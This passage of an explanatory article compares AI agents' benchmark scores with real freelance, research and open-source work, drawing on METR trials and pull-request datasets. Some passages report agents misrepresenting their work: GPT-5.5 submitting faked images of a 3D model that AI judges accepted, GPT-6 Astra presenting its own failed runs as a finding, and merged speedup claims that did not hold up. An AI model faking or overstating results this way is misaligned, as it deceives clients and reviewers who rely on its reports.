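| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
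| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise before July came from the harness. In the July tests, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for changes until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted its run, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

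A limit of $150 is high for projects with a median price of $200. Mazeika and colleagues also measure autoflation, the percentage by which agents reduce the cost of the whole set of projects. If one project costs $100 and another $900, and an agent completes only the first, for $10, the automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI judges, after calibrating the judges on older models. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated their automation rates, by a factor of almost 3 for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. WebVoyager's judging model similarly often accepted what an agent wrote in its answer as true.

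### The same models on other benchmarks

Anthropic's table also has scores for the newest models on more conventional benchmarks. OSWorld 2.1 and FrontierCode 2.0 are later versions of tests described earlier. FrontierSWE is another coding test, AutomationBench covers business workflows, and AA-Briefcase covers knowledge work. The last column shows Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Lead |
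|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1, partial credit | 83.5% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 2.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% | 49.1% | 3.6 points |
| AA-Briefcase, by rubric | 61.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% | 66.1% | 4.9 points |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 7.6 points |
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 8.9 points |
| RLI | 17.9% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 41.3% | 20.0 points |

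Fable 5.2 ranks first among these four models on all five other scores, as it does on RLI. A buyer choosing one of the four for freelance projects could have used any of those scores, but couldn't have predicted from them that Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. The order below first place varies, but that matters less because Opus 5.5 and Astra are only one RLI project apart and Fable 5.1 is eight projects behind Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench with a score of 53.9%, but Anthropic's table has no RLI score for Gemini, so the table doesn't show whether that lead carries over to freelance projects.

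The gaps between models also differ across benchmarks. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 13.1 points on FrontierCode but only 3.4 on RLI, while Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on FrontierCode and 20 on RLI. Multiplying scores by a constant, as with the invented shops, can't correct for that. The gaps differ less when measured by failures. Fable 5.2 fails 25% fewer RLI projects than Opus 5.5, and its shortfall from a perfect score is 20% smaller on FrontierSWE and 16% smaller on OSWorld 2.1.

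One likely reason for the jump is that clients accept or reject whole projects. If a project had 20 parts and an agent got each right 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 21% of projects. At 95.7% per part, it would complete about 41%, but a test that gives credit for each part would show a gain of only three points. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how a small improvement on one test and a large one on another can both be accurate.

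Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that the RLI result alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. He also notes that Opus 5.5 keeps a slight edge on some tests in which a judge compares finished work, such as the head-to-head version of AA-Briefcase, where it scores 1,800 points to Fable 5.2's 1,785. Model rankings can therefore differ even among tests of finished office work.

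In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 also reports that this pattern did not hold on RLI. METR's time horizons depend on the pattern, so a time horizon measured on code is a doubtful guide to which freelance projects an agent can finish.

### Real projects, but no waiting client

RLI's projects are real, but no client is waiting for the agent's work. An evaluator who spends 11 minutes on a set of building plans may miss a mistake that a builder would find. On the other hand, a client who receives only eight seconds of a video can ask for the rest, whereas on RLI the project fails.

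The choice of projects also affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which agents may find harder. They also left out back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily check it in their web-based viewer, and programming is one of the things agents do best.

People score 100% by definition, because the freelancer's own work is the standard. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably fail sometimes. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. If evaluators accepted a second freelancer's work at the same rate, Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be 61% of the human rate. The 68% comes from a different kind of work, so the 61% only indicates how much a human baseline could change the comparison.

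In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested agents on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

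In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A client without technical knowledge might have accepted that report. In a follow-up for Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the top two on the group's index of general capabilities, and none met the standard for employees.

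### Developers who were slower with AI

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still help a person finish it. METR tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Because of this randomisation, comparing the recorded times shows the effect of the tools.

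Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, according to the restated results in METR (2026). The 95% confidence interval is 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been small. The developers thought AI was speeding them up (*METR’s developer productivity research*, 2026). People's impressions of how much time an agent saves them are therefore weak evidence, even when they know the work well.

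The trial covers only the tasks that developers submitted. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work, where AI might have helped more. If others did the same, the result is accurate for the submitted tasks but too pessimistic about AI's effect on the developers' work as a whole.

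### A follow-up that lost its comparison

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

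For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven. AI saves 15% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will find no saving.

The measurements had other problems. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long the task took. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time saved and that AI was speeding up developers by early 2026, but its data provide little evidence of how much.

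*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. One estimate, a 20% overall speedup, deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI to explore how much the missing tasks and developers could matter, rather than to make a forecast.

### Why an agent that passes tests can still cost time

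A benchmark counts the tasks an agent passes but not the time a person spends on it. Let *T* be the time the person would need alone, *c* the time spent instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work, and *p* the chance that the work is good enough. If the person has to start again after a failure, the average time with the agent is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is shorter than *T* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*.

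If a task takes an hour by hand and handling the agent takes 25 minutes, the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 42% of the time. The average time per task, including doing the failed ones by hand, is 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 64 minutes at 35%. An expert who could do the same task in 30 minutes needs an agent that succeeds more than 83% of the time. This may help explain the 2025 slowdown, since METR had recruited people who knew their projects well.

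Repairing a failed attempt can be quicker than starting again. Rough figures from METR's 2025 staff review are 42 minutes for repairs and 1.3 hours for the original work. On those figures, a developer would save time if instructing, waiting and checking took less than about 36 minutes in total. Developers lose little time by waiting if they have something else to do, which is one reason why people who run several agents at once may save more.

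A benchmark could therefore predict *p* perfectly and still predict time saved poorly, because *T* and *c* depend on the user. The trials also don't compare one agent with another, so they can't show whether agents with higher benchmark scores save more time.

### Merge rates of agents' pull requests

Agents also propose changes to public software projects, usually as pull requests, which a project can merge or close. *AIDev* (2026) introduces a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents in 116,211 repositories. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects they like.

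*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) narrows this subset to 7,156 closed pull requests with a permissive licence and at least one review or comment from somebody other than the creator. The table sets its acceptance rates beside the size of the subset before filtering, which comes from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026):

| Agent | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept | Accepted |
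|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 2,002 | 9% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 569 | 37% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 139 | 30% | 71.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,194 | 44% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,252 | 47% | 61.6% |

The filter removed 91% of Codex's pull requests, compared with about half of Devin's, so the remaining ones may be very different selections of each agent's work. The 78% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Codex succeeds.

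The agents also get their tasks in different ways. A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which then opens the pull request itself. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly, and the pull request appears under the developer's name. These developers can throw away a bad attempt before anyone else sees it, so the dataset omits such failures, which a benchmark would count.

Other analyses give different figures and rank the agents differently. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Copilot's acceptance rate is only 45%, and Codex has the highest rate in most types of task, with 92% for documentation. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude comes first, though its lead over Codex could be due to chance. In that analysis, the odds that a project merges a pull request are about seven times as high for Claude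 as for Devin, while the acceptance rates in the table imply a ratio of only 1.6.

Adjusting for the type of task helps only partly, because projects differ too. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 8.3% of the repositories in the AIDev subset received pull requests from more than one of the five agents, so most comparisons are between agents that worked on different projects. Only 39.7% of the pull requests drew a review or comment from another account, so many merges may reflect only the developer's own opinion.

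A merged change may also include human work. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a finding that projects merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those only after people had revised them. METR's maintainers judged a single attempt that nobody had corrected, so their lower acceptance rate need not contradict the higher rates on GitHub.

These datasets are also hard to match with benchmark scores. They record which product made each change, such as Cursor, while benchmarks usually rank models, and the model behind a product can change. Merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin were higher in the fourth quarter than in the first, but Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the fourth. Those two products probably did not get worse at programming. People may have given them harder tasks as they came to trust them, or new users may have chosen tasks less carefully.

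### Merged fixes that make nothing faster

Maintainers can be wrong to merge a change. *Merged, Not Measured* examines 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the attempts that were no longer open. In one case, Devin reported cutting the time for a calendar function from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported rerunning the measurement.

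Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers reran, 18 achieved the speedup the agent had claimed, three achieved a smaller one, and nine brought no real improvement. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program does on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small, so the true share of merged fixes that achieve the claimed speedup could be from about 42% to 75%. The sample also includes only fixes that changed a test, which most of the 1,262 did not.

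Rejection was also an unreliable sign that a fix didn't work. Of the 23 rejected fixes that the researchers could rerun, six did what the agent had claimed. If the merged and rejected samples were both typical, about 45% of all closed fixes would deliver their claimed gain, while projects merged 57%. That estimate is rough because the researchers chose the rejected fixes differently from the merged ones and tested them mostly on workloads that agents had built.

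Merged fixes worked more often than rejected ones, so a merge is still some evidence that a fix works. But a project's past experience with the agent predicted acceptance better than the evidence supplied with the fix. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent gained a record in a repository, while fixes with tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them. An agent can therefore have a high merge rate partly because developers use it where people already trust it.

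Agents do much worse on benchmarks of the same kind of work. In one that *Merged, Not Measured* cites, agents solved fewer than 5% of 102 optimisation tasks, and in another their speedups were less than a quarter of the experts'. These benchmarks require agents to match an expert on hard problems, while a maintainer may be happy with any improvement to a slow function, so the 50-point gap doesn't mean that the benchmarks understate what agents can do by that much.

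### What companies report from their users

A company with many users could compare a benchmark directly with results in its product. It could assign two models to users at random, then check whether the model that scored higher on the benchmark also had more of its changes accepted and needed fewer corrections. The users would bring their own tasks, and random assignment would prevent one model from systematically getting easier ones.

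Customer testimonials are much weaker evidence. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, an engineer at the software company Vercel said his team had finished projects in a few days that it had spent weeks on with other models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic selected these accounts for the launch. The company has an interest in choosing its happiest customers, and METR's first trial showed that even sincere users can misjudge the time they save. Franzen suggests that teams measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

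They could also record the cost. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its high effort setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per unit of text, but averaged $12.82 per task at its maximum setting for nearly the same score. Raising Fable 5.2 to its maximum setting increased its cost to $44.70 per task and gave a lower score than the cheaper setting just below it. A team that chose a model by list price, or raised the effort setting, could pay more for work that was no better.

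In one case, a test result changed daily work at Epoch AI. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The people who judged the test also use the charts, so a pass probably means the chart is usable at work. Epoch AI then removed the task from its evaluation. The average score of 65% therefore leaves out the task that agents did best, which Epoch AI has already partly automated.
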